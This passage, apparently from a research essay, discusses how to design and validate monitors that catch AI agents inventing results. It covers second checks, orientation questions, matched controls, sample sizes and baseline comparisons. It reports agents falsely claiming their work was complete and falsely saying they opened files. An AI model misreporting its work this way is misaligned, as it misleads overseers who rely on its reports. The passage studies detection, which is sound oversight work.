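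If a second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, running it on the flagged claims cuts the 116 alarms to about 26, of which 16 (62%) are correct. Two AI judges may well make the same mistakes, so a better second step is to open the file or rerun the test. That is often quick enough that 98 false alarms do little harm, whereas a person who had to investigate all 116 alarms would probably start to ignore them.

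A monitor can also check claims of completion first, since errors are likely there. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

### How to validate the check

In a validation study, two people would trace each claim to its source without seeing the detector's score or the agent's answers to the monitor's questions. Badave and colleagues told their reviewers to ignore an AI judge's verdict at first, but the verdict was in the file each reviewer received, so it may have influenced some of them.

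In the same data, a flag for whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified had an AUROC of 0.91, while the best trained classifier reached 0.69. But the flag and the label may partly record the same judgement, because anyone who notices an invented result is unlikely to call the reasoning justified.

Orientation questions carry a similar risk. If the agent falsely says it opened queue.py, and the researchers count that statement as both the wrong answer and the invention, the question will seem to predict inventions perfectly, much as disorientation was bound to identify patients whose diagnosis required it. The questions should therefore cover different events from the claims the researchers label. The study would then show whether an agent that is wrong about its files is also more likely to have invented something else. It may not be, since different failures in models can have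 different causes, but a wrong answer would still reveal an error about the files.

The controls should be long sessions without fabrication, matched to the sessions with fabrication by model, kind of task, number of turns, amount of tool use and number of times the software summarised the history. In some of these controls, the model will fail orientation questions because a summary left something out, just as Kopelman's schoolteacher no longer confabulated noticeably but still didn't know the date. Without these controls, the researchers would overestimate the check's specificity.

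Easier controls may have inflated the score of Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues' detector, which had an AUROC of 0.95 on questions about clinical trials. The researchers drew the sound answers largely from prompts that included a full summary of the trial, and the hallucinated ones largely from prompts with only its title. The detector could therefore have scored well by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. The researchers also used an AI judge to label the answers.

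Selecting only hard cases distorts the result too. *AgentHallu* (2026) kept only the agent sessions on which four AI judges disagreed. This makes the test demanding, but accuracy on it doesn't show how a detector would perform in ordinary use. A study should therefore also include an unselected series of sessions to measure ordinary performance and the base rate.

The researchers should choose the questions, scoring rules and cutoff using one set of sessions, then test them once on another. The new sessions should come from different users and projects, and some should come from a newer model. Splitting the data by claim isn't enough, because the same invention could then appear in both sets. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their test data. They estimate that picking the best one inflated its AUROC by only 0.002, but the inflation could be much larger in a study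 with few sessions.

The study also has to be large. If 2% of claims are ungrounded, it takes about 5,000 claims to find 100 ungrounded ones. If the check catches 90 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 84% to 96%, and wider if the ungrounded claims cluster in a few sessions. With only ten ungrounded claims, the same as the number of confabulating patients in Nahum and colleagues' study, catching nine would give an interval from about 55% to nearly 100%.

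Finally, an evaluation should compare the check with simpler methods on the same sessions, such as flagging the longest answers, flagging every claim of completion, or asking a strong model to find unfaithful claims. The simple prompt that Yang, He and colleagues tried scored about 80%, so a monitor that interrupts an agent with questions would need to do clearly better than that to justify the interruptions.
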